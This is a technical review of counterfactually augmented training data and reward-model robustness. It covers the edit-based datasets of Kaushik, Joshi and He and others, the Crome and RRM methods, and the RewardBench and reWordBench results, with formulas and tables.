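The hard score is misleading by itself. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with less weight on examples where the preferred answer was longer. The hard score rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but the easy score fell from 87.6% to 46.3%, so the model had largely switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones. RM-Bench reports averages and has no equivalent of contrast consistency. If it gave credit only when all nine comparisons were right, the score could have been at most 42.0% before the change and 46.3%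 after it, and most of the apparent gain would have disappeared.

It is less clear how well RM-Bench predicts a reward model's usefulness in training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between four reward models' RM-Bench scores and the scores of the language models trained with them, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), warns more generally that a reward model's accuracy on such comparisons may not match its performance in selecting answers or in reinforcement learning.

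RM-Bench also provides no document or image to check, so a reward model has to rely on facts learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) illustrates another problem with tightly controlled pairs. It tested a public reward model, Tulu 3, on 1,880 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers, written from templates to keep length, tone and fluency the same. Pairs taken from real model outputs gave a different result, because their unfaithful answers were fluent and well structured, and the reward model scored them higher for it. The templates isolate the effect of faithfulness, but a reward model in use has to weigh faithfulness against the other differences between two answers.

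## Counterfactually augmented text: small edits used as training data

Counterfactually augmented data are ordinary training examples plus minimally edited copies with changed labels. Most of the evidence on them comes from film reviews, yes/no questions and natural language inference. Several studies have tested whether the money would have been better spent on ordinary examples.

### Rewriting film reviews until the verdict flips

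For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. Two workers revised each of 2,500 IMDb reviews, and the researchers kept one acceptable revision at random. This left 2,440 pairs, of which 1,707 were for training.

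They did the same for 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset in which each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. Workers edited only the premise or only the hypothesis, aiming for each of the two other labels, so every original pair received four edits. Three other workers checked each edit, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set had 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits.

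Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.14. The two datasets contain 11,504 edits, so each usable edit cost about 94 cents.

The table compares BERT with a simple linear classifier that only counts words.

| Training reviews | BERT, original | BERT, revised | Linear, original | Linear, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.0% | 51.0% |
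| 3,414 original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 revised | 88.5% | 95.1% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 60.9% |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on revised ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers left such words in place when they reversed a review, so the words no longer predict the label in the combined data. With training sets of equal size, including the edits lowered the two models' accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 to 1.7 points and raised it on revised ones by 9 and 33 points.

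However, the same workers' edits supplied both the training and test sets, so a model may have learned the workers' editing habits. BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. Unlike POVID's edits, these ran in both directions, so signs of editing don't reveal the label by themselves. But a model could detect those signs and then reverse the label that the rest of the review suggests.

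That trick would not work on text nobody had edited, so the tests on other sources are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and training on the edited data beat training on the same amount of original data in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. Some simpler models gained far more. Naive Bayes, another word-counting method, gained 15.7 points on Amazon. Part of these larger gains seems to come from the tests having unequal numbers of positive and negative items. In a later paper with balanced tests, naive Bayes gained only 4.3 points on Amazon, while BERT still gained 2.3 to 10.2 points on the three sources.

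The paper doesn't report how the models trained on 19,000 original reviews did on these sources. That comparison matters to a developer because edits are much scarcer than labelled film reviews.

### Editing the premise or the hypothesis

In SNLI, changing the premise makes an evidence-swap pair, and changing the hypothesis makes an answer-edit pair. The researchers trained BERT on each kind separately.

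| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| Edited premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Edited hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Originals and both kinds of edit, about 8,300 | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Originals only, about 8,300 | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |

Training on edited premises lowered accuracy on edited hypotheses by 9 points compared with training on half as many originals. Training on edited hypotheses improved accuracy on edited premises, but BERT still scored 19 points lower there than the model trained on edited premises. Results on Aarnes and Setty's numerical claims were similar, and here the edits came from one project and the texts were equally short.

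The edits removed the shortcut they targeted, which was predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 originals, 44.0% after training on the augmented set, and 32.4% after training on the edits alone. Always giving the most common label scores 34.7%. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the inference models on data from another source.

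### The same number of ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained the language model RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented examples, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the roughly 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They did 20 runs on each training set, with varied settings. They tested out-of-distribution performance on MNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of text, whereas SNLI's all describe scenes.

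The augmented set did no better on MNLI than the same number of ordinary examples, although it beat the 1,700 originals. The researchers suspect that this gain came from more varied wording rather than the pairing. The originals contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, the augmented set 42,500 and the ordinary sets 60,200. With only three kinds of training set, this is a correlation at best, and the ordinary sets had the most variety but did no better than the augmented one.

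Adding 6,600 checked edits to the 1,700 originals made the model less robust on one set of challenge examples, where it did worse than the model trained on the originals alone. These examples append "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which adds the word "not" but leaves the correct label unchanged.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely reason. In SNLI, most hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, and the share was even higher among the edited examples, presumably because workers found that adding "not" was an easy way to create a contradiction. On the same challenge examples, a model trained on edits scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Hypotheses that repeat nearly all their words from the premise are mostly entailed, meaning the premise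 implies them, and the edits strengthened that pattern as well.

Joshi and He also varied the amount of training data. On MNLI, edits beat ordinary SNLI examples only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With larger sets, ordinary data did equally well and then better. The result also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT and may already have learned much of what the edits teach.

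Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) got a different result from the same edits. Their paper *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* found that training on edits generally works better than training on the same amount of ordinary data, for both reviews and inference. Their shorter paper from earlier that year, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, was more cautious, concluding that edits don't always work better. The gain on reviews is better supported, while for inference the effect at equal size is probably small enough that training settings determine whether edits help or hurt.

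### How cheap an edit has to be

Comparing training sets of equal size assumes that an edit costs as much as a new example. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) compared edits and new examples at equal cost. Workers took about 4,000 yes/no questions from BoolQ and added or removed up to four words to flip the answer. They kept editing until a trained model had low confidence in the right answer. After other workers checked the questions, 17,323 remained, including the originals.

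Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit $r$ units. A group of $c$ questions, made up of one new question and $c-1$ edits of it, then costs $1+(c-1)r$, and a budget $b$ buys

$$C = \frac{b}{1+(c-1)r}$$

groups. For a budget of 1,500 and groups of four, this gives:

| Cost of an edit, $r$ | Groups | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 0.33 | 750 | 3,000 |

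When edits cost as much as new questions, the grouped data did about as well as the alternative, 1,500 unrelated questions, on two of three tests. Edits were the better buy once the cost ratio $r$ fell to about 0.6. At that ratio, Khashabi and colleagues report gains of 9% on the expert-made contrast set for BoolQ and 4.5% on yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The second gain was measured on only 260 questions, so it amounts to about 12 more correct answers.

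The advice then depends on the true value of $r$. The researchers paid $0.20 per edited question. They didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost and assumed $0.60, which gives $r = 0.33$. Huang and colleagues assume that making an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, which makes $r$ about 1, and Joshi and He cite a separate study that found similar costs per example. These different assumptions about $r$ lead to opposite advice, even though the experiments don't really contradict each other.

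The full datasets allow another comparison at nearly equal size, since BoolQ has 9,427 training questions and the edited collection has 9,727.

| Training data | BoolQ | Expert edits of BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Edited collection | 78.6% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

The edited collection does better on the new source, but it scores 7.5 points lower on BoolQ itself and, surprisingly, slightly lower on the experts' edits. The combination does best on two tests, but it also has twice as much data.

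The value of an edit therefore depends on what is scarce. All of these studies find that each added edit helps when original texts are scarce, as with a rare language or a small set of real user questions. When the number of examples is fixed, edits have little or no advantage outside sentiment analysis. When the budget is fixed, their value depends on the price of an edit relative to that of a new labelled example. Film reviews that come with star ratings cost almost nothing to label, so a $0.65 edit is worth buying only if a model can learn something from it that it wouldn't learn from thousands of free reviews.

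### How an edit can hide a valid feature

An example from Joshi and He shows why edits can fail even when every label is right. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis contradict the premise. The word "two" occurs in both versions with opposite labels, so a model trained to predict the label learns to compare the verbs and ignore the number. It will then accept a hypothesis about three children who are eating.

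A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Fan and colleagues divide the features of a text into three groups, which can be simplified to three single features. Feature $e$ is valid, and workers edit it. Feature $u$ is also valid, but workers leave it alone. Feature $s$ is a shortcut. Each averages $+m$ for positive texts and $-m$ for negative ones, with its own strength $m$ and the same amount of random noise. The best linear classifiers then have these weights, up to a common factor:

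| | Weight on $e$ | Weight on $u$ | Weight on $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $m_e$ | $m_u$ | 0 |
| Trained on ordinary data | $m_e$ | $m_u$ | $m_s$ |
| Trained on originals and edits | $m_e$ | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, $e$ changes with the label while $u$ and $s$ stay the same, so $u$ and $s$ lose their weight. Evidence-swap pairs work through the same cancellation, which removes whatever the two versions share, whether or not it is a shortcut.

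Fan and colleagues measure how close each classifier is to the ideal by the cosine of the angle between their weights, where 1 means the same direction:

$$\cos_{\text{ordinary}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_e^2+m_u^2}{m_e^2+m_u^2+m_s^2}} \qquad \cos_{\text{edits}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_e^2}{m_e^2+m_u^2}}$$

Suppose the shortcut is as strong as the two valid features together, with $m_s^2 = m_e^2+m_u^2 = 1$. Ordinary data then gives 0.71. Editing the dominant valid feature, with $m_e^2 = 0.8$, raises this to 0.89, but editing the weaker one, with $m_e^2 = 0.4$, lowers it to 0.63. Edited and ordinary data do equally well at $m_e^2 = 0.5$. Joshi and He use a stricter measure, the squared error on data where the shortcut has become random, and prove that edits do worse than no edits when $m_e^2$ is below about 0.77.

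In practice, workers don't all edit the same feature. If 90% of edits change $e$ and 10% change $u$, the average association between $u$ and the label falls to a tenth of what it was, instead of to zero. The variety of edits determines how much of the valid information survives. It may also explain why edits work better for film reviews, where a few opinion words express most of the verdict, than for inference, where changing almost any word can make a hypothesis false.

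To test this, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on edits of each type.

| Training data, 1,400 examples | Word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
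| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions improved on the type of edit they were trained on, but did worse than ordinarily trained models on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases, a broad category that overlaps with the others, hurt performance on other types less. When the researchers kept the total at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types.

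The BoolQ results fit the theory less well. Training with word swaps improved accuracy on every other type of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits, and the ordinary questions may have kept the model using the other features.

Fan and colleagues also found the problem in individual film reviews. RoBERTa trained on ordinary reviews classified "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style" as positive with 99% confidence. After training on edited reviews, it leaned towards negative. Workers had mostly swapped opinion words without changing sentence structure, so the model gave too little weight to the "but". Their remedy adds two terms to the training loss, one that favours features that predict the label equally well in originals and edits, and one that penalises differences between an original and its edit that should not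 affect the label. Average accuracy on new sources rose by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

### Competency problems, and when edits remove a shortcut

Deciding whether a feature is valid or a shortcut requires judgement, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard. In a competency problem, no single feature gives any information about the label, so when there are two labels, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. They argue that understanding language is a competency problem. The word "amazing" occurs mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader also considers whether the writer is being sarcastic or wrote "not amazing". By this standard, every correlation between a single word and the label is a shortcut.

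People who write or collect examples create such correlations without meaning to. In the paper's model, someone draws examples from an unbiased source but throws out a share $r_i$ of the negative ones that contain word $i$. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with this word is

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

which is 67% if they throw out half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring this figure down, and it makes smaller biases detectable. In a simple test that allows two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times counts as biased above 60%, while one that occurs 10,000 times counts as biased above 51%.

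*Competency Problems* then analyzes when local edits remove the bias. Let $s_i$ be the probability that an edit changes the label, given that word $i$ is in the edited text, and $e_i$ the probability that an edit adds or removes this word. If all these quantities are independent, the edited texts are free of bias for word $i$ only if the original data had no bias, or $e_i = 1$, or $s_i = 1/2$. An editor can't add or remove every word in every text, so if the data start out biased, edits must in practice change the label half the time to remove the bias.

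The reason is easy to see for a word that stays in the text. If a share $q$ of the texts with this word is positive before editing, the share afterwards is

$$q' = q(1-s) + (1-q)s, \quad\text{so}\quad q' - \tfrac12 = (1-2s)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

If $q = 90\%$ and the edits always flip the label, $q'$ is 10%, so the bias is equally strong in the opposite direction. If the edits flip the label half the time, $q'$ is 50%.

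The film-review edits always flip the label, which is fine for words that both versions contain, provided the originals stay in the training set. The condition concerns the edited texts alone, but Kaushik and colleagues train on originals and edits together, and pooling 90% with 10% in equal numbers also gives 50%. Always flipping the label doesn't help with words that the edits introduce, such as "not".

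The researchers checked their condition on the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb. On BoolQ, the median probability of a label change was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a significant bias. On IMDb, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumptions are unrealistic for human edits, so the condition is better used as a check during data collection than as a guarantee.

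### Do edits mark the right words?

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) defend the method in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, arguing that human editors find the words that determine the label. In their theory, a model that measured the true cause of the label perfectly would not need features that merely occur alongside it, but measurement error makes the model rely on those features too. Adding noise to the cause should therefore make the model rely more on those features, and adding noise to those features should make it rely more on the cause.

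They tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and by 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The editors' words mattered most on Yelp, the new source, as the theory predicts. Words that automatic methods identified as important to a model did not show this pattern.

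The experiment supports the claim that edited words are valid features, but it doesn't show that the unedited words are dispensable. Replacing the unedited words with random ones lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.6 points on Yelp and, in natural language inference, by about 5 points on MNLI. Some of this loss may have occurred because random words make a text stranger. But we would also expect a loss if editors had left some valid features untouched, so the defence is compatible with Joshi and He's criticism.

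Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the human editors. They used four style-transfer programs, which rewrite a positive text as a negative one or the reverse. Human edits beat all four programs with every type of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Kaushik and colleagues write that training on the programs' rewrites often beat training on the same amount of original data, but it did so in only 8 of the 48 comparisons in their results. Fan and colleagues also report worse results from two sets of edits made by substituting words automatically. RoBERTa averaged 90.3% on new sources after training on the original reviews alone, 91.6% with human edits, and 81.6% and 83.8% with the automatic ones.

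### Edits written by language models

Better language models made automatic edits more fluent and allowed larger changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites that stay close to the original review but change more than the minimum. In some settings these worked better as training data than the human edits, and they improved accuracy on new sources. This fits the finding that variety matters, since a larger rewrite changes more features at once.

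In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) produced edits for question answering in much larger numbers. For each question in SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, a search system found other passages, and a language model wrote a similar question with a new answer. Automatic filtering left about 50,000 to 70,000 examples, depending on the method. The researchers added these to SQuAD, trained a small RoBERTa model and tested it on six other datasets. The average gain was 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on which of six language models wrote the questions, and accuracy on SQuAD itself hardly changed.

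These gains on new data are larger than those in the inference studies, but part of the gain may come from having more data, since the main comparison is with training on SQuAD alone. The new examples also include new passages as well as new questions, so they are further from minimal edits than anything the Mechanical Turk workers wrote. Sachdeva and colleagues link the gains to the variety of the generated questions, but the averages support this only loosely. Training on questions from the language model Flan-T5, which were among the most varied, gave a gain of 2.95 points, while training on the least varied questions, from an older generation method, gave 2.94.

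Later studies also leave open how augmented data compares with ordinary data. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 examples plus model-written edits of them with BERT trained on the 500 alone, so the training sets differ in size as well as content. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a multilingual study, uses human-written edits as its out-of-distribution data. This tests whether a model can handle another editor's style, which is easier than handling another kind of text.

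Adding model-written edits to the training data can lower accuracy even on the original test set. *Macro* (2026) trains a language model to write better label-flipping edits and adds them to the training data for two classification tasks. These edits improved accuracy on both original test sets, while edits from a model that was only prompted lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. The prompt can also narrow the range of edits. For natural language inference, *SALAD* (2025) only turns entailed hypotheses into contradictions and the reverse, so its edits never involve the third label, "neutral".

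Khashabi and colleagues' ratio $r$ compares the cost of an edit with the cost of a new example. A language model can write edits for a fraction of a cent, but it can write new examples just as cheaply, so $r$ is back near 1, where human edits had little advantage over new questions. To show that model-written edits are more useful than new examples, a study would have to compare equal numbers of each, written by the same model and filtered the same way.

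## Crome: edited answers for training text reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method for training text reward models on edits written by a language model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash edits answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. Edited text improved classification only weakly compared with equal amounts of ordinary data. Crome combines the edits with pairs labelled as ties.

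### Raising or lowering one quality at a time

For each question, Gemini names five qualities that a good answer should have and lists what would raise or lower each. It then writes five versions of the chosen answer, each with one quality made worse, and five versions of the rejected answer, each with one quality improved. A language model checks whether each version clearly changes the intended quality and no others.

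In one example from the paper, a user asks for a table with two potential causes of global warming. For this request, Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The table below shows two of the resulting pairs and a tie of the kind Crome adds.

| Pair | Question | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered accuracy | causes of global warming | the chosen answer, and a copy in which greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" | the original wins |
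| Raised accuracy | causes of global warming | the rejected answer, and a copy which adds that the gases trap heat | the copy wins |
| Tie | an unrelated one, such as how to become an electrician | any two answers about global warming | neither wins |

Format is often a shortcut, but here it counts as a real quality because the user asked for a table. Choosing the qualities separately for each question makes it possible to count format only when it is relevant.

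The edits are cheap compared with human work, but they take many model calls. Judging by the prompts in the appendix, each original pair needs one call to name the qualities, five to list what affects them, ten to write the edits and ten to check them, or about 1.6 million calls for the whole dataset.

### Ties on an unrelated question

An edit can change surface features along with the intended quality. For example, a clearer answer is often longer, so a reward model trained only on edits might learn to prefer longer answers. To counter this, Crome takes two answers to the same question, puts them under an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model should not prefer one for its style.

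The training loss adds up both kinds of pair:

$$L = \sum_{\text{preferences}} -\log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the ties, which is 1 in the experiments. The preferences include the original and edited pairs. The tie term is half the sum derived earlier for evidence-swap pairs, so it is lowest when the scores are equal. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which must be a misprint, because minimizing it would push the scores apart.

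A tie gives less protection than a reversed label. Suppose a scorer ignores the question and prefers the better-looking answer by a margin $d$. If the data contain one ordinary preference and one tie for the same two answers, its loss is

$$\log(1+\exp(-d)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1+\exp(-d)) + \log(1+\exp(d))\big]$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, at a margin of about 1.1. If a reversed label replaced the tie, the best margin would be zero, and without the tie it would have no limit. The tie therefore shrinks a preference based on the answers alone but doesn't remove it.

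A reward model could also satisfy every tie and keep its length bias where it matters, by scoring all off-topic answers equally but still preferring the longer of two on-topic answers. Only pairs with relevant answers can correct this, such as pairs in which an edit makes an answer wordier and therefore worse.

### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

The main comparison for Crome is RRM, an earlier method that needs no edits. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes each prompt with its two answers and adds the two answers from each of two other examples. This yields 14 new comparisons per prompt. In eight, an original answer is compared with a borrowed one and is labeled the better one, even if people had rejected it in its own pair. The other six compare two borrowed answers and are labeled ties.

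Before any filtering, every answer wins four of these comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Favoring an answer's style therefore gives the scorer no advantage on average, and it has to use the prompt. The prompt serves as the evidence, as in crossed pairs. But the borrowed answers are about unrelated topics, so the scorer can reject them just by checking whether the answer's topic matches the prompt's.

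Liu and colleagues applied this to about 700,000 preference pairs. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It gained 14 points on Chat Hard, which contains conversations whose answers differ subtly, and lost 4 on Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. A language model trained on the new reward model's preferences wrote answers 29% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from the other comparisons. A later paper, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), also found the borrowed answers effective.

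### Keeping the pairs that a baseline gets wrong

RRM and Crome both produce more pairs than they use. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original data, estimates the probability $p$ that the second answer is better. The researchers keep a new pair only if

$$|p - y| > 0.2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the second answer should win, 0 if the first should, and 0.5 for a tie. This removes preferences that the baseline gets right with more than 80% confidence. The ties that remain are those where the baseline clearly prefers one of two useless answers, so they target its actual shortcuts without anyone having to name them.

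The drawback is that a mislabelled pair is likely to be kept, because a good baseline's prediction differs from its label. Crome starts with roughly 600,000 edited pairs and 60,000 ties. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so about 150,000 new pairs, or 23% of those generated, are kept. If 5% of the generated pairs had wrong labels and all of them were kept, they would make up 22% of the new data. The check on each edit should remove many of them before filtering, but the paper gives no error rate.

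### A theorem about ideal edits

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that edits can teach a reward model the real qualities even if there are many unknown shortcuts. They assume that every feature of an answer is either present or absent, and that the true reward depends only on a few real qualities and on pairs of them. An ideal edit flips one real quality and leaves the others unchanged. They also assume that shortcuts don't depend on the real qualities, so the edit doesn't change the shortcuts either.

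Under these assumptions the shortcut features are the same before and after an edit, and their own effects cancel out of the score difference. Combinations such as "accurate and long" remain. The proof shows that, over many random edits, the remaining features overlap little enough for a regression that favours few non-zero weights to separate them. With $k$ real qualities, $\ell$ shortcut features and $m$ edited pairs, the error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to

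$$R\left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the total size of the true weights outside the few largest. The number of shortcuts enters only through a logarithm, so a thousand times as many shortcuts would need only moderately more data.

The guarantee has little bearing on Crome as the researchers ran it. Its constants require more than 80 real qualities to guarantee exact recovery of even one weight, whereas Gemini lists five for each question. The regression also uses the exact difference in true reward, while the real training data contain only a label.

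Real edits also break the assumptions. The paper's diagrams show some shortcut features changing along with the real qualities, so it adds ties, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the global-warming example, the edit meant to lower clarity deletes the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which makes the answer shorter and less complete. The edit meant to lower conciseness makes the answer contradict itself about whether cleared land reflects more or less sunlight. Both edits passed the automatic check. The labels are still right, since the edited answers are worse, but a reward model can't learn from them how much clarity or conciseness matters by itself.

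### Results on RewardBench and reWordBench

The researchers trained two kinds of reward model: a pairwise model, which takes both answers as input and predicts which is better, and a Bradley-Terry model, which scores each answer separately. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The UltraFeedback column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source, and the last column gives accuracy on reWordBench, a test with altered inputs.

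| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 74.55 | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 59.97 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 64.68 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 72.71 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 74.60 | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 61.48 |
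| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 74.75 | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 65.69 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 74.00 | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 69.81 |

Crome has the best average in both forms. Chance doesn't explain its lead, because the RewardBench averages varied by less than a point across three training runs. Crome is slightly worse on UltraFeedback itself, as expected if it relies less on shortcuts that work there.

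Most of the lead over RRM comes from Safety, which tests whether a reward model prefers refusals when they are appropriate. The researchers also trained two smaller base models, and across all six combinations of base model and form, Crome gained 6.5 to 12.4 points on Safety. It lost to RRM on Chat in five of the six, by up to 2.2 points, and on Chat Hard in three, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. The Chat Hard losses are a concern for a method meant to keep style from swaying the reward model, because plausible-looking wrong answers matter most in that category.

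Crome may also have benefited from Gemini's knowledge. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, wrote the edits, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method matters more than the model behind it, although switching to the weaker model cut the lead by at least half.

The Crome paper doesn't include a matched-budget control. The plain model was trained on only the original 60,000 pairs, while Crome was trained on 3.5 times as many. RRM had a similar amount of data to Crome, so quantity alone doesn't explain Crome's lead over it. However, Crome's additional pairs contain a lot of text written by a stronger model, whereas RRM's reuse existing text. A fair control would have Gemini write and label about 150,000 ordinary pairs of answers. Without it, the results can't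 show whether small edits are better than other data from the same source.

### Changes that should not affect the ranking

reWordBench comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the two answers unchanged. Some alterations paraphrase the text or add typing errors, so that "ocean" becomes "pcean". Others put ten quotation marks around each answer, or add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a coding item. In the mathematics items, they swapped the two answer formats that usually give the preferred answer away, which cut the accuracy of one reward model from over 95% to 73%. The specialised scoring model with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

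The original test data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test from its description. Pairwise Crome beat the other models on 21 of 23 alterations. Accuracy fell from RewardBench to reWordBench by 21.3 points for the plain model, 17.9 for RRM and 15.1 for Crome. Of Crome's 8.0-point lead over RRM on reWordBench, about 5.3 points reflect higher accuracy before any alteration, and 2.7 reflect greater resistance to the alterations. This split is approximate because some alterations apply only to certain items.

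Wu and colleagues' own remedy uses label-preserving pairs. They paraphrased each training answer and penalised the squared difference between its score and the paraphrase's. They also tried adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same target score. The table gives accuracy before and after the alterations.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty for different scores |
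|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty forces scores together, which makes a reward model more consistent but can also make it miss differences that matter. It reduced the drop in accuracy from the alterations in every category, including for alterations that look nothing like a paraphrase. However, it lowered accuracy on the unaltered items by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and on Safety it also lowered accuracy on the altered items.

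Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie within Crome, including ties between an answer and its paraphrase. For another kind, they rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style. Edits combined with any of these ties did better than edits alone. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, and ties with matched content did best on reWordBench.

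The ties seem to matter more for Crome than for RRM, probably because RRM's other comparisons already balance style between winners and losers. Crome's edits introduce new patterns, such as longer answers when Gemini improves completeness, and the ties help offset them.

### Picking the best of many answers

In a test closer to actual use, the researchers generated several answers to each RewardBench prompt, had each reward model pick one, and used GPT-4 to compare the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%. With 32 answers, it preferred Crome's in 45% and RRM's in 22%. The rest were ties, which became less common with more answers, presumably because the two models picked the same answer less often. Excluding ties, Crome's share of wins stayed at about two thirds as the number of answers grew.

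The safety results are less encouraging. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, harmful requests got harmful answers more often as the number of answers to choose from increased.

| Answers to choose from | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
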